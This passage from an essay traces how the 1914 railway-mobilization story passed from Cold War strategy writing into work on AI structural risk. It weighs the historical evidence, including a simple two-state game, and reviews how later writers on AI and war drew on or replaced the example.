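He also gave an example of how applying the lesson could cause harm. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. They followed a policy suited to calming a frightened neighbour, although Hitler was not acting out of fear.

Jervis cited Schelling's work on surprise attack when discussing the incentive to strike first. The citation shows that he borrowed the theory of preemption from Schelling, but it doesn't establish whether his account of 1914 also came from that work.

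Six years later, in its summer 1984 issue, the journal *International Security* published articles whose titles or stated aims drew the comparison with nuclear policy. Jack Snyder's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* explained the armies' attacking plans in terms of their own interests. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, blamed the war largely on an exaggerated faith in attack and promised to end with implications for current American policy.

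Van Evera's footnotes show most clearly who borrowed from whom. He called Jervis's article "pathbreaking" and cited it on the dangers that arise when attack is strong. On preemption, he cited the chapter of *Arms and Influence* in which Schelling discusses trains and bombers. In his opening pages, he cited Tuchman only for evidence of French and Belgian enthusiasm for attack, not for the claim that railways forced war. He listed railways among the inventions that had strengthened the defender.

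The journal published another article on the subject in 1986, by Scott Sagan, followed by an exchange between Sagan and Snyder. A later collection reprints these pieces alongside Jervis's article, according to a contents list from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. An earlier book had gathered five of the journal's essays on 1914. The bookseller Powell's quotes its introduction, in which Steven Miller explains why the subject still troubled people in the nuclear age. He mentions a local event growing into a global war, leaders apparently losing control, and military needs crowding out diplomacy, all of which could equally describe an imagined nuclear crisis.

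### Gavin's chapter on the railroad analogy

By 2017 Gavin had applied the comparison to computer networks in his chapter for *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, a collection of fourteen analogies edited by George Perkovich and Ariel Levite. He remarked that American policymakers in a crisis usually think first of the Munich Agreement of 1938, whereas scholars of international relations are more likely to cite July 1914. Those scholars had based many of their main ideas on the July 1914 crisis, including the security dilemma, inadvertent escalation and preemptive war.

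Gavin distinguished what happened in July 1914 from what users of the analogy believe happened. He reported that historians had challenged the older notions that the war was inadvertent, that miscalculation drove it, or that strict adherence to mobilization schedules caused it. Many international relations scholars still used old accounts. For example, they relied on the West German historian Fritz Fischer, many of whose arguments other historians had contested or even discredited. Fischer is best known for stressing German ambitions, so not all of the outdated history Gavin had in mind supported the timetable story.

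He did not want people to give up analogies. They will use them anyway, so the sensible course is to help them do it more safely. He borrowed a comparison from the historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt, who likened teaching policymakers to use history to teaching teenagers about sex.

In Gavin's account, Austria-Hungary debated for more than three weeks, under no pressure from railway schedules, before it sent its ultimatum. The chief of its general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, wanted to crush Serbia, while the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, wanted to avoid war. Austria-Hungary sent the ultimatum only after Germany had given it strong backing.

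Since 1905, Europe had also come through two crises over Morocco, one over Bosnia and two Balkan wars without a war among the great powers, which had railways and war plans throughout. Anyone who blames the trains alone for war in 1914 therefore has to explain why they did not lead to war earlier. Changes in the plans might be part of the reason, but so might changes in what governments wanted.

Users of the analogy believe a more orderly account. As Gavin reconstructs it, railways made war more likely in two ways. The first is preemption, the familiar story of rigid plans that appeared to interlock. The second developed over years rather than days, as German leaders could see that French and Russian railway building would erode their advantage in speed. If they thought war was coming anyway, 1914 was a better time to fight than 1917.

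Gavin's title mentions only preemption, but the second mechanism is the logic of preventive war. Railways play a role in this logic, but their timetables do not force leaders into war. A German leader who reasoned this way would have been choosing war while the odds were good.

Gavin then compared railways with cyber capabilities and found four similarities:

- Both mainly help other forces. A train cannot hold ground, and neither can a computer virus.
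- Both were civilian technologies that transformed economies, which makes military uses harder to pick out and broad restrictions expensive.
- Both brought societies into closer contact, with more trade but also more friction.
- Both compressed space and time, and so could put decision-makers in a crisis under more pressure.

The differences he listed are at least as important for the timetable story.

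| | Railways in 1914 | Cyber capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for war | Everyone can see who is mobilizing and for what purpose. | It is unclear who is preparing, how, or why. |
| Measuring a rival's strength | Analysts can count lines and rolling stock. | Strength lies mostly in software and skilled people, which are hard to assess before use. |
| Changing course | Staffs can hardly alter a movement once it has begun. | Operators can adapt quickly and adjust the scale of an attack. |
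| Tracing an attack | The train's origin and destination are plain. | The attacker may never be identified. |
| Who has them | Mainly states. | States and others. |

Cyber capabilities lack the rigidity that makes the railway story dramatic. Gavin still saw a risk of preemption, because a government may strike early if it cannot measure its rival's capability or trace an attack, and fears that a first strike will disable its communications. The outcome resembles the one in the 1914 story, but the causes are secrecy and flexibility rather than fixed schedules. He judged the analogy "at best, an imperfect fit", and noted that a study by the consultancy Booz Allen had looked for cyber lessons in disease outbreaks, food safety and wildfires, but not in the July Crisis.

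He wrote that "Railways did not cause World War I". In his view, the powers went to war over political rivalries, and analysts should study those before asking whether a technology favours attack. He gave technology a supporting role, saying that the idea that new capabilities, including railways, might make a war short and decisive probably encouraged governments to gamble.

He still drew a lesson about institutions from 1914. Governments could by then move armies much faster than before, but their means of sharing and weighing information had not kept up. Adversaries had few places to negotiate. Allies hid plans from one another, and soldiers and civilians in the same government often did too. He concluded that counterparts of the United Nations, NATO and the American National Security Council might have stopped the escalation in July 1914, even if the rivalries remained. For cyber conflict,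 he recommended that governments get better at processing information and making decisions under attack.

This lesson can hold without the strict timetable thesis, but only if leaders would have used extra time and better information to avoid war. If some of them wanted to fight, a council chamber would have helped less. Gavin's "might" is about as strong a claim as the historical evidence supports.

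His notes cite Van Evera's article and the book of essays from *International Security*, so he certainly drew on the 1984 issue. They do not cite Schelling, Taylor or Jervis, and their only reference to Tuchman is an article about her influence on Kennedy.

Gavin's chapter was in print well over a year before Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their piece. Both describe the arrangements of 1914 as "interlocking", but Gavin applied the word to the war plans of different states, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe applied it to train schedules. The story is told so often that the shared word doesn't prove they had read him. Still, anyone looking for a recent discussion of the railway example in 2019 could have found Gavin's chapter, which already included the historians' objections.

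## The example in AI writing after 2019

The structural perspective spread further than the railway example that introduced it. Across six later texts on structural risk or on AI and war, only Dafoe himself uses railway mobilization to make the point of the 2019 article. He does so in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he doesn't name 1914 or the First World War.

Dafoe had also written about structural risk twice before the interview. *AI Governance* (2020) explained why people concerned about the long-term future should support research on governing AI. His chapter with the same main title, written in May 2022 for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, surveyed the whole field. The fourth text on structural risk, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* by Clarke and Whittlestone, drew mainly on the 2019 article and on a talk by Zwetsloot.

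The other two texts are about war. Five months after the Lawfare article appeared, Scharre (2019) examined the dangers of military AI in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, written for a workshop co-organized by the Stanley Center for Peace and Security. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Michael O'Hanlon warned in a short Brookings commentary, *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, that a lead in AI might tempt a government to attack.

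| Text | The 2019 article | Railways and the First World War | Main illustrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre, 2019 | Not mentioned in the text | The war as a result of industrialization; nothing on railway mobilization | Industrialization, stock-market crashes, the Cuban missile crisis |
| Dafoe, 2020 essay | Not named, but its definition of misuse returns almost word for word | Neither | The combustion engine |
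| *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* | Main source | Neither | Fossil fuels, avalanches, the Uber crash |
| Dafoe, handbook chapter, 2022 | Cited | Railways as a technology with many uses; nothing on 1914 | Nuclear weapons, the Boeing 737 MAX, the Uber crash |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Discussed | Railway mobilization, without a date or the name of the war | The Cuban missile crisis, railways |
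| Brookings | Not mentioned | German railways as a source of overconfidence | Wars that aggressors expected to win quickly |

Six texts are too few to show that nobody else adopted the example. But Dafoe wrote three of them, and Clarke and Whittlestone worked closely from his article, so a standard illustration ought to appear in these texts. Other examples from the article were reused. Clarke and Whittlestone kept the avalanche, the nuclear forces that can no longer be hidden and the Uber crash, although they wrongly described Elaine Herzberg as a passenger. Dafoe kept the nuclear case in his 2020 essay and the Uber crash in the handbook chapter.

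One reason may be that interest moved to dangerous trade-offs between safety and performance, which the Uber crash illustrates but the railway story does not. In the handbook chapter, Dafoe cited the 2019 article for the risk that rivals in a race to build AI will cut corners on safety. Clarke and Whittlestone likewise put such trade-offs first in their list of AI risks with structural causes.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also suggested an alternative. Near the end of the 2019 article, they urged social scientists and historians to join discussions of AI policy, because many of them study how bad outcomes such as climate change, segregation and war come about without anyone wanting them. Climate change later became the more popular illustration.

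### Engines, fossil fuels and industrialization

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe used the combustion engine where the 2019 article had used railways. He listed four risks that arose from it: urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. He wrote that one can hardly blame such harms on the carelessness or malice of particular people, or point to one agent who could have prevented them by acting differently.

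This works for sprawl and climate change, but less well for the two military items. Germany's leaders planned their blitzkrieg campaigns, and conquering neighbours with tanks counts as misuse under the 2019 article's broad definition. Dafoe may have meant the more indirect effect that engines made attack more promising and so left every state less secure. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that technology can shift the balance between offence and defence, which can make war more tempting or make governments more afraid of attack. He cited Jervis's 1978 article for this, but not its discussion of the years before 1914.

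The engine example can illustrate slow and diffuse effects, which a crisis lasting days cannot. The engine's contribution to climate change is also much less disputed than the railways' contribution to the First World War. But Dafoe's list, unlike the railway passage, does not explain how the technology led anyone to a harmful decision, so readers have to supply a separate mechanism for each of the four harms.

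Dafoe's fullest historical example in the essay was the failed attempt to place nuclear weapons under international control in 1945–46. The example is about individuals, although the essay recommends looking at structure. He used it to argue that nobody can draft a workable plan for controlling AI many years ahead, because so much will depend on circumstances and personalities. By his account, the most serious proposal would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer, General Leslie Groves nearly scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly.

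Clarke and Whittlestone used fossil fuels in almost exactly the way the railways had been used. They wrote that technology can do harm even if it works as planned and nobody sets out to misuse it, and gave the effect of fossil fuels on the climate as their example. Fossil fuels pass the counterfactual test more easily than railways do, because if one oil company had closed, most of its customers would have bought from another, and the climate would have warmed by about the same amount.

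It is less clear that nobody is to blame. The legal categories listed in the discussion under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* include "oblique intent", which covers harm that a person does not aim for but knows will be a side effect. A company that kept selling coal after learning what it does to the climate would be closer to oblique intent than to an innocent mistake.

The incentives also differ, because a government that expected to lose by mobilizing late was tempted to hurry, while a country that delays cutting its emissions is tempted to wait, since it saves money and still benefits from other countries' cuts. Someone who learned about structural risk only from fossil fuels might therefore look for harms that build up over decades and overlook those that arise within a week.

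Scharre wrote about the First World War as well as the Second. The industrial revolutions let states turn their new productivity to violence, policymakers were unprepared, and the two wars killed tens of millions of people. Scharre attributed the greater destruction to the net effect of industrialization rather than "one or two specific uses of industrial technology". His examples include the machine gun, which led to trench warfare, and radio, which made the blitzkrieg possible.

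He chose industrialization because he expected AI to change war in a similar way, through many applications at once, unlike "a discrete technology like a fighter jet or locomotive". If he was right, it may be a mistake to look for one application of AI that will have the effect railways supposedly had in 1914.

In the handbook chapter, by contrast, Dafoe listed rail transport with printing, electricity and computers as a general purpose technology, one that many parts of the economy use and that makes further inventions possible. He and Scharre were partly describing different things, since a locomotive is a machine, whereas rail transport includes lines, stations and timetables. The 1914 example depends on the wider meaning, because the pressure on governments came from the whole rail system and from the armies that had planned around it.

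Scharre also used "mobilization" more broadly than a general staff would have in 1914, to mean turning entire societies to "total war", which mostly happened after the fighting had started. His argument may help explain why the war was so destructive, but not why it began that summer. It is structural in the loose sense that no one person could have stopped industrialization. But in his account, leaders went wrong because they failed to understand what had changed, not because industry pushed them towards a choice they would rather have avoided.

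### Pressure to act first

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked why "evals", the tests companies use to check a new AI model for dangerous capabilities, would have difficulty detecting structural risks. Dafoe answered that these risks are often indirect effects of a technology on society. He gave the example of the railroad, which according to a number of historians gave a great advantage to whoever mobilized first and made mobilization irreversible because the deployment schedule was so hard to stop, and he said that "a railroad-level eval" would not have revealed this.

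The two properties Dafoe named differ from those in his 2019 article with Zwetsloot, which described decisions as speedy and all-or-nothing. A government with an all-or-nothing system cannot mobilize against only one neighbour, but it may still be able to change its mind, which an irreversible system rules out. Nicholas II changed his mind on 29 July 1914, before general mobilization had begun, so if Russian mobilization was irreversible, it became so only later.

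Dafoe called the advantage of mobilizing early a "first-strike advantage", a term that fits nuclear strategy better. A nuclear first strike might destroy the weapons the other side would use to retaliate. An army that began mobilizing a day before its rival had not yet struck anything, and its lead was useful only if it could attack, or prepare its defences, before the rival was ready.

In other respects, Dafoe claimed less than before. He dropped the statement that many people think the war resulted largely from defensive decisions, and he mentioned the railroad's impact on geopolitics without saying that it helped cause a war. He also left out the warning that scholars still debate the railways' importance, although he kept the phrase "it was argued".

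In 2019 the example illustrated how a technology can do harm without misuse or malfunction. In the interview it illustrated the limits of testing a technology by itself, and it is more convincing in this role because the point does not depend on whether the timetables led to war. An engineer who tested track and locomotives would learn how many trains a line could carry, but not how a neighbouring general staff would respond.

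The effect may still have been foreseeable. The officers who drew up the schedules knew how hard it would be to change them, and they knew a good deal about the railways across the border. A comparable inquiry into AI would look at both what a model can do and what rival states plan to do with it. Dafoe thought that structural risks usually need a government response, or an international one if the risk crosses borders.

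His other example was the Cuban missile crisis. He said that the nuclear weapons had no design flaw and the leaders were not criminals, but that a geopolitical structure led them to choose dangerous brinkmanship. Unlike the crisis of 1914, this one ended without a war, so it can illustrate a risk but not the resulting harm. The same objection also applies to it. If Nikita Khrushchev had not sent missiles to Cuba, there would have been no crisis there in October 1962, though the rivalry might have produced one somewhere else.

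The missile crisis has served as an example of both rivalry between states and trouble inside a government. In the handbook chapter, Dafoe had used it for the second purpose, citing the Kennedy administration's struggles with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, as a case of an organization whose aims diverge from those of the leaders it serves. Both descriptions can be correct, and historians of 1914 face a similar choice of emphasis.

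Pressure to act first is structural in the 2019 article's sense. It comes from what a rival might do, and any competent and well-meaning leader in the same position would feel it as long as going first remained an advantage. Clarke and Whittlestone's example of AI that helps states find and sabotage each other's nuclear launch facilities also illustrates this pressure.

The handbook chapter mentions "extreme first-strike advantages" as one way AI might increase the risk of war. But when Dafoe estimated how dangerous a race between great powers could be, he used a war of attrition model, which involves a different kind of pressure. Two players keep raising the risk or the losses from the conflict until one gives up. The other takes the prize, and neither recovers its losses.

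Under the usual simplifying assumptions, each player spends on average a third of what it expects the prize to be worth. Suppose a leader thinks winning the race would be as much better than the present as a nuclear war would be worse. Spending a third of the prize's value is then equivalent to accepting a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, so Dafoe concluded that such a leader should be willing to race up to a 33 per cent risk. But the third is an average, so some players in the model would stop earlier and others would go further.

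Dafoe expected real races to be worse. Leaders might not understand the contest they were in, and economists joke that the way to raise $100 quickly is to hold an auction of this kind for $10. Leaders might also be overconfident, or feel that national honour was at stake. Each might believe its own side was being careful and the other reckless, and take greater risks in response. Dafoe took his examples of competitive recklessness from business, citing Boeing's approach to the 737 MAX and Uber's efforts to catch up in self-driving cars, though July 1914 would have been an obvious source.

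The model also differs from the railway story because a war of attrition rewards the side that holds out longest, while a mobilization race favors the side that moves first. A competition to develop AI could last for years, with companies and governments accepting a little more danger at each step, and might never require anyone to act within hours. Railway mobilization would be a poor illustration of such a competition, even though people call both races.

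### Loss of control to a schedule or a machine

The popular account of 1914 also holds that leaders could not stop the trains once they had set them moving. Writers on military AI worry about a similar loss of control, but more often illustrate it with stock markets. Scharre described the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which the US market lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. Brittle algorithms, high-speed trading and an unstable market contributed, as did people who exploited the predictable behaviour of trading programs. Two years later, a faulty algorithm at the trading firm Knight Capital Group lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

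Regulators responded to flash crashes with circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly. On one day in 2015, price swings tripped more than 1,200 of them in markets around the world. Scharre pointed out that war has no outside authority to call a halt, so states would have to build circuit breakers into their own systems.

Dafoe also used flash crashes, in the handbook chapter and in the interview with 80,000 Hours, where he noted that the authorities in 2010 could halt trading and unwind the trades. Wiblin worried in the interview that AI-run armed forces might fully escalate a conflict in minutes. The July Crisis was slow by comparison, taking 12 days from the ultimatum to Serbia to Britain's entry into the war. This may be one reason markets have largely replaced railways as an illustration of speed.

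Scharre's example from the Cuban missile crisis is closer to the railway story than a malfunctioning trading program is, because the trains of 1914 ran as intended. American leaders had decided to attack if Soviet forces shot down a US reconnaissance plane over Cuba, but they changed their minds when it happened. An autonomous system with the original instructions would have attacked without malfunctioning. The leaders' mistake would have been believing that they knew in advance what they would want.

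On 1 August 1914, Wilhelm II changed his mind about a war plan, and Moltke told him that the army could not carry out the change. Officers and a lack of alternative plans stood in his way, whereas with an autonomous weapon the obstacle might be its programming. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made a related point in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They wrote that leaders who use autonomous systems in a crisis commit themselves to actions specified beforehand.

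They explained that a human commander can interpret an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which the AI systems of the time could not. Better systems would reduce this problem, but they would not entirely remove the problem of committing in advance, because leaders may not know what they want until the crisis comes.

Horowitz and Scharre also came close to the conclusion of the railway passage. They wrote that even if armed forces make their AI safe and secure, "properly functioning AI systems could create challenges for international stability." They had in mind a war too fast for people to keep up with, which some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". Commanders might then reluctantly hand decisions to machines because the enemy had already done so.

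To illustrate this danger, the CNAS report quotes Robert Work, whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also quoted. Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". The report also uses an example from the First World War, but it chooses poison gas rather than railway mobilization. Armies may have introduced gas sooner because they were competing.

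Loss of control is structural in the 2019 sense when rivalry causes it. If one army delegates decisions because another army's machines are faster, a single cautious commander can do little except accept a disadvantage. If a general staff automates a plan to make its own work easier, the result is better described as an organizational failure. If an algorithm misclassifies an exercise as an attack, that is an accident, though competition may have led the army to use the algorithm before it was ready.

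Automation might also give leaders more control over their own forces. In the handbook chapter, Dafoe observed that the telegraph and radio greatly reduced the freedom of ambassadors and ship captains. He expected autonomous weapons to have a similar effect, because commanders could carry out orders without relying on officers who might object, for example to shooting civilians. A ruler with such weapons would have no Moltke to tell him that the plan could not be altered, but he would also have no officers to refuse a reckless order.

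People can also lose control slowly. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) wrote about organizations that ask language models for help with policy and strategy. Because the problems are complex, mistakes are hard to detect. Users therefore come to trust the models more than they should, oversight weakens, and others copy what has become normal practice. Pilditch included declining human skill and increasingly similar decisions among the effects that reinforce one another.

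Pilditch calls this use of AI "misuse," meaning reliance, without malice, on a tool for work it may not do well. The risk is structural because each organization's choice changes the incentives of the next. It involves no deadline or need to fear a rival's first move, so a more useful comparison might be the years before the 1914 war, when governments came to depend on plans that few politicians understood.

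### Overconfidence in a quick victory

O'Hanlon mentions the railways of 1914 but draws a nearly opposite lesson from them. In the Brookings commentary, he argued that wars often begin when an aggressor develops a theory of rapid and relatively easy victory, often based on new technology. According to O'Hanlon, Germany's "marvelous railroad system" and its large output of weapons made its leaders overconfident, and the Schlieffen Plan was the result. He does not mention interlocking schedules or pressure to mobilize first.

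In O'Hanlon's account, the railways encouraged Germany, which attacked because it expected to win. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead described a government that hurried because it might lose by waiting. O'Hanlon's account is closer to Gavin's view that new capabilities, including railways, probably encouraged governments to gamble on a short war.

O'Hanlon feared that AI could have the same effect, because it can speed up fighting and attacks on command systems. A government might come to believe it could quickly kill or disable the enemy's leadership. He supported the warning with examples from other wars. Hitler sent troops into the Soviet Union in 1941 without winter coats. The United States expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong, and in 2003 it expected precision weapons to make the Iraq war easy. Vladimir Putin may have thought in 2022 that Ukraine would fall almost as easily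 as Crimea had in 2014.

These cases show that overconfidence is common among governments that start wars, but not how often new technology leads to war. Measuring that would also require counting the governments that acquired a new weapon and stayed at peace. O'Hanlon conceded that rapid victories sometimes happen and that some wars begin without any expectation of one. He also noted that Hitler's success against France had fed his confidence before the attack on the Soviet Union. That victory may have misled Hitler as much as the technology did.

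The Schlieffen Plan is also weaker evidence of overconfidence than O'Hanlon suggests. Jervis linked the plan to Germany's position between France and Russia. O'Hanlon considers only the possibility that a general staff chooses a risky plan because it trusts its railways, but it might also choose one because every other plan looks worse.

O'Hanlon's lesson is the least structural that writers on AI have drawn from the railways. It concerns an aggressor, so by the broad definition the war would be a case of misuse, and a more sceptical leader might have declined to attack. His remedy fits this reading, since he addressed his warning to leaders in the United States, China and elsewhere. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, by contrast, had asked for norms and institutions that would change many people's behaviour together.

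Overconfidence could still have a structural side. If a technology makes attack look easy to nearly everyone who studies it, replacing one leader may make little difference, because the successor will probably have the same advisers and belief. Horowitz and Scharre suggested something like this in the CNAS report, writing that having AI systems might change policymakers' beliefs about their ability to win. They added that AI might instead make military strength easier to judge, which could prevent some wars that begin in miscalculation.

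The hope of a quick victory can also strengthen the pressure to act first. A general staff that expects to win if it attacks early usually expects to do worse if it waits, so both confidence and fear give it reason to attack. Schelling thought the worst kind of confrontation was one in which both sides think this way. Germany's leaders in 1914 may have trusted their railways and also worried about how fast Russia was improving its own.

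## The case that 1914 was structural

On a structural reading of 1914, the danger came from the position the governments were in, and almost any competent leader in that position would have felt it. In its strongest form, the argument is that mobilizing before a rival brought a real military advantage, railway schedules ruled out partial mobilization, and leaders mainly feared mobilizing second, so replacing any one leader would have left the risk of war about the same.

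Much of the evidence comes from Van Evera, who complained that American strategists had long assumed the war was preemptive without clarifying whether or how this was true. He looked for the motives behind five decisions: Russia's preliminary measures of 25–26 July, its partial mobilization on 29 July and general mobilization on 30 July, France's preliminary measures between 25 and 30 July, and Germany's surprise attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège at the start of the war. He inferred most of the motives from circumstances because the participants left only patchy testimony.

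### The value of a head start

In July 1914 generals counted their advantage in days or even hours. Joffre warned the French cabinet that once Germany began preparing, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. On 30 July Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize because every hour of delay made matters worse.

Van Evera worked out how much time a state could really have gained. Adversaries detected most major secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within a day or two, so the largest possible lead was roughly two to four days, and it could be much shorter. Russia ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. on 30 July. Rumours reached Berlin late that night and reliable confirmation at 11.45 the next morning. Germany ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m., 19 hours after the Russian order.

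A two-day lead mattered less against an army that needed a month or more to assemble. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, seems to have thought that Germany could safely mobilize two or three days after Russia because it would still finish first, although at other times he favoured moving early.

Mass mobilization also made a lead harder to get, because a state had to notify the hundreds of thousands of men it was calling up. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently hoped to keep general mobilization quiet. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Van Evera quotes, reported "real stupefaction" at the Russian foreign ministry when the German ambassador arrived on the morning of mobilization with a red mobilization poster.

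Liège is the best example of a real advantage from moving quickly by rail. The fortress controlled a railway junction that the German army needed, with its bridges and tunnels intact, to advance through Belgium. German troops therefore had to arrive before the Belgians had prepared their defence. They took the fortress more slowly than planned but in time for the advance to continue. This advantage existed only for a state that meant to march through Belgium.

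Van Evera concluded that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive", which is a weaker claim than the popular story that the race to mobilize explains nearly everything.

### Half measures

Russia provides the main evidence that the schedules allowed nothing between full mobilization and none. On 28 July its leaders announced that they would mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone the next day. Their generals told them only afterward that no plan for this existed. General Anton Denikin later called the idea a "pure improvisation". The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, warned the tsar that after a partial mobilization it would take a long time to restore normal conditions for any further mobilization. The chief of the general staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, told Sazonov that general mobilization could not follow once partial mobilization had begun. Russian leaders believed they had to either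 mobilize fully or back down.

The generals may have exaggerated how hard it would be to improvise a partial mobilization. Van Evera found this plausible, though he noted that historians disagree, and he suggested a motive. Officers who thought partial mobilization dangerous had a reason not to plan for it, because ministers might use the plan, and the same reason to stress the difficulty of improvising one. If that was their motive, the missing timetable reflected a military judgment as much as a shortage of track.

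Other half measures did exist, such as Austria-Hungary's mobilization against Serbia alone. A more defensible claim is that half measures were risky for a state with enemies on more than one frontier, because troops and trains committed to one frontier were hard to move to another.

Even a ready plan for partial mobilization might not have kept the peace. According to Van Evera, Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one. He concluded that people had overstated how much Russia's inflexible plans contributed to the war. But his evidence on German attitudes is mixed, since he also found that German leaders had encouraged Russia to think they would tolerate a partial mobilization.

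### Fear of mobilizing second

Leaders in several capitals talked as if mobilizing second would mean disaster. Russia's agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, predicted "certain catastrophe" if his country delayed. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, feared that a late mobilization would leave East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, at Russia's mercy.

Some of these fears had a basis in experience. During the Balkan crisis of 1912, Austria-Hungary had secretly mobilized in Galicia, its province on the Russian border, and Russian intelligence had missed it. Joffre read a dispatch from the French ambassador in Berlin that was dated 21 July but had taken a week to arrive. It convinced him that Germany had been preparing in secret for at least seven days.

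However, Joffre and Sazonov both described their fears in memoirs written after the war, when fear of the enemy was a more respectable motive than ambition. Generals who wanted a mobilization order also had reason to make delay sound fatal.

The governments' actions may be better evidence. They tried to conceal four of the five measures Van Evera studied, which suggests they valued a head start. But Russia announced the fifth, its partial mobilization, to Germany and Austria-Hungary. France delayed full mobilization until Germany had issued ultimatums to Russia and France and so taken the blame. Governments whose greatest fear was being late would probably not have given up time in this way.

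### A two-state example

An invented example shows how much this kind of fear can explain. Two states each decide whether to wait or mobilize without knowing what the other will do. The numbers rank the outcomes for each state, with higher numbers being better.

| | Slower railways | Faster railways |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 4 each | 4 each |
| One mobilizes and the other waits | 3 for the one that mobilizes, 0 for the one that waits | 3.5 for the one that mobilizes, −2 for the one that waits |
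| Both mobilize | 1 each | 1 each |

Let *p* be one government's estimate of the chance that the other will mobilize. With slower railways, waiting is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p*, or 4 − 4*p*, and mobilizing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 3 − 2*p*. Waiting is better when 4 − 4*p* is greater than 3 − 2*p*, which is true when *p* is below 1/2.

Faster railways raise the payoff for mobilizing alone from 3 to 3.5 and lower the payoff for being caught waiting from 0 to −2. Waiting is now worth 4 − 6*p* and mobilizing 3.5 − 2.5*p*, so the limit falls to 1/7. The first change alone would have lowered it to 1/3, and the second alone would have lowered it to 1/4.

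Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its neighbour will mobilize. With slower railways it waits, because waiting is worth 3.2 and mobilizing 2.6. With faster railways it mobilizes, because waiting is worth 2.8 and mobilizing 3. Faster railways alone change its decision, without making it more aggressive or suspicious, as a structural explanation requires.

Yet peace remains possible in both columns because mutual waiting is an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. Even with the faster railways, a state that is sure its neighbour will wait gets 4 by waiting and only 3.5 by mobilizing. Mutual mobilization is also an equilibrium, since a state that expects its neighbour to mobilize gets 1 by mobilizing and −2 by waiting. The faster railways do not determine which equilibrium the two states will reach, but they raise the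 risk. For waiting to be the better choice, each government must now be more than six-sevenths sure that the other will wait, up from more than half before.

Short accounts of 1914 often leave out this step. The main points of Game Theory 101's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of World War I*, an online course page, are that everyone preferred peace, that no one was willing to wait for the other to attack, and that perceived first-strike advantages led to war. In the example, governments that prefer peace and face a penalty for being second still wait if they trust each other enough. An explanation of the war therefore also has to cover why trust ran out in 1914. Past crises, diplomatic messages and the characters of particular ministers could all affect *p*.

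The example leaves out a good deal. There were more than two governments, and they could watch each other and respond within a day or two, so a state that waited could still mobilize. The example also gives both governments the highest payoff for peace. If one of them valued mobilizing against an unprepared neighbour at 5, it would mobilize whatever it expected the neighbour to do, and fear would not be the reason.

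### Belief in the power of attack

Waiting to mobilize is very dangerous only if an enemy can use a few days' lead to take a lot of territory. Van Evera attributed Europeans' belief that this was possible to what he called a cult of the offensive. He wrote that every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine between 1892 and 1913.

Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, even offered a proof that better firearms favoured the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers have a surplus of 1,000 bullets a minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but Foch ignored that the attackers are crossing open ground while the defenders are behind cover.

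The war soon showed how wrong the belief was, which is a problem for the railway example because a false belief about attack is not a property of railways. As Van Evera recognized, railways helped the defender. An invader has to march beyond the end of its own working lines, while the defender can bring up reserves on intact tracks. The true payoffs in 1914 might therefore have looked more like those in the left-hand column of the table, although the leaders acted on those in the right-hand column.

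Van Evera also imagined how the crisis would have gone if the railways had been the same but Europe's leaders had understood the strength of the defence. They would have felt less need to mobilize first, and armies that did mobilize might have hurried to their own trenches instead of across frontiers. He thought the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have been a minor disturbance, soon forgotten.

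Railways still have a place in his explanation. He named three causes of the perceived incentive to move first: the faith in attack, the belief that a state could mobilize secretly for a short time, and the reserve systems that let armies multiply their strength in two weeks. No army could have used its reserves so quickly without railways, but on his account railways were dangerous only in combination with the first two causes, which were mistaken or exaggerated ideas.

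A defender of the structural reading could reply that a belief held by nearly every general staff is itself part of a leader's circumstances. A minister who doubted it in July 1914 would have had few senior officers to support him. This is a fair reason to call the war structural, in the sense that it was hard for one person to prevent. It is a much weaker reason to think the technology created the pressure, since better military analysis could have relieved that pressure without any change to the railways.

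The general theory is also less secure than Van Evera's article suggests. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), James Fearon compared the idea that offensive advantages cause war with the record of European wars and found the support "decidedly mixed". The evidence for the idea is that the major powers have been at peace since nuclear weapons appeared, and that states that share a border have been much more likely to fight than states that do not. Fearon meant this as a brief assessment and thought the idea deserved a full test.

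### Plans made for allies

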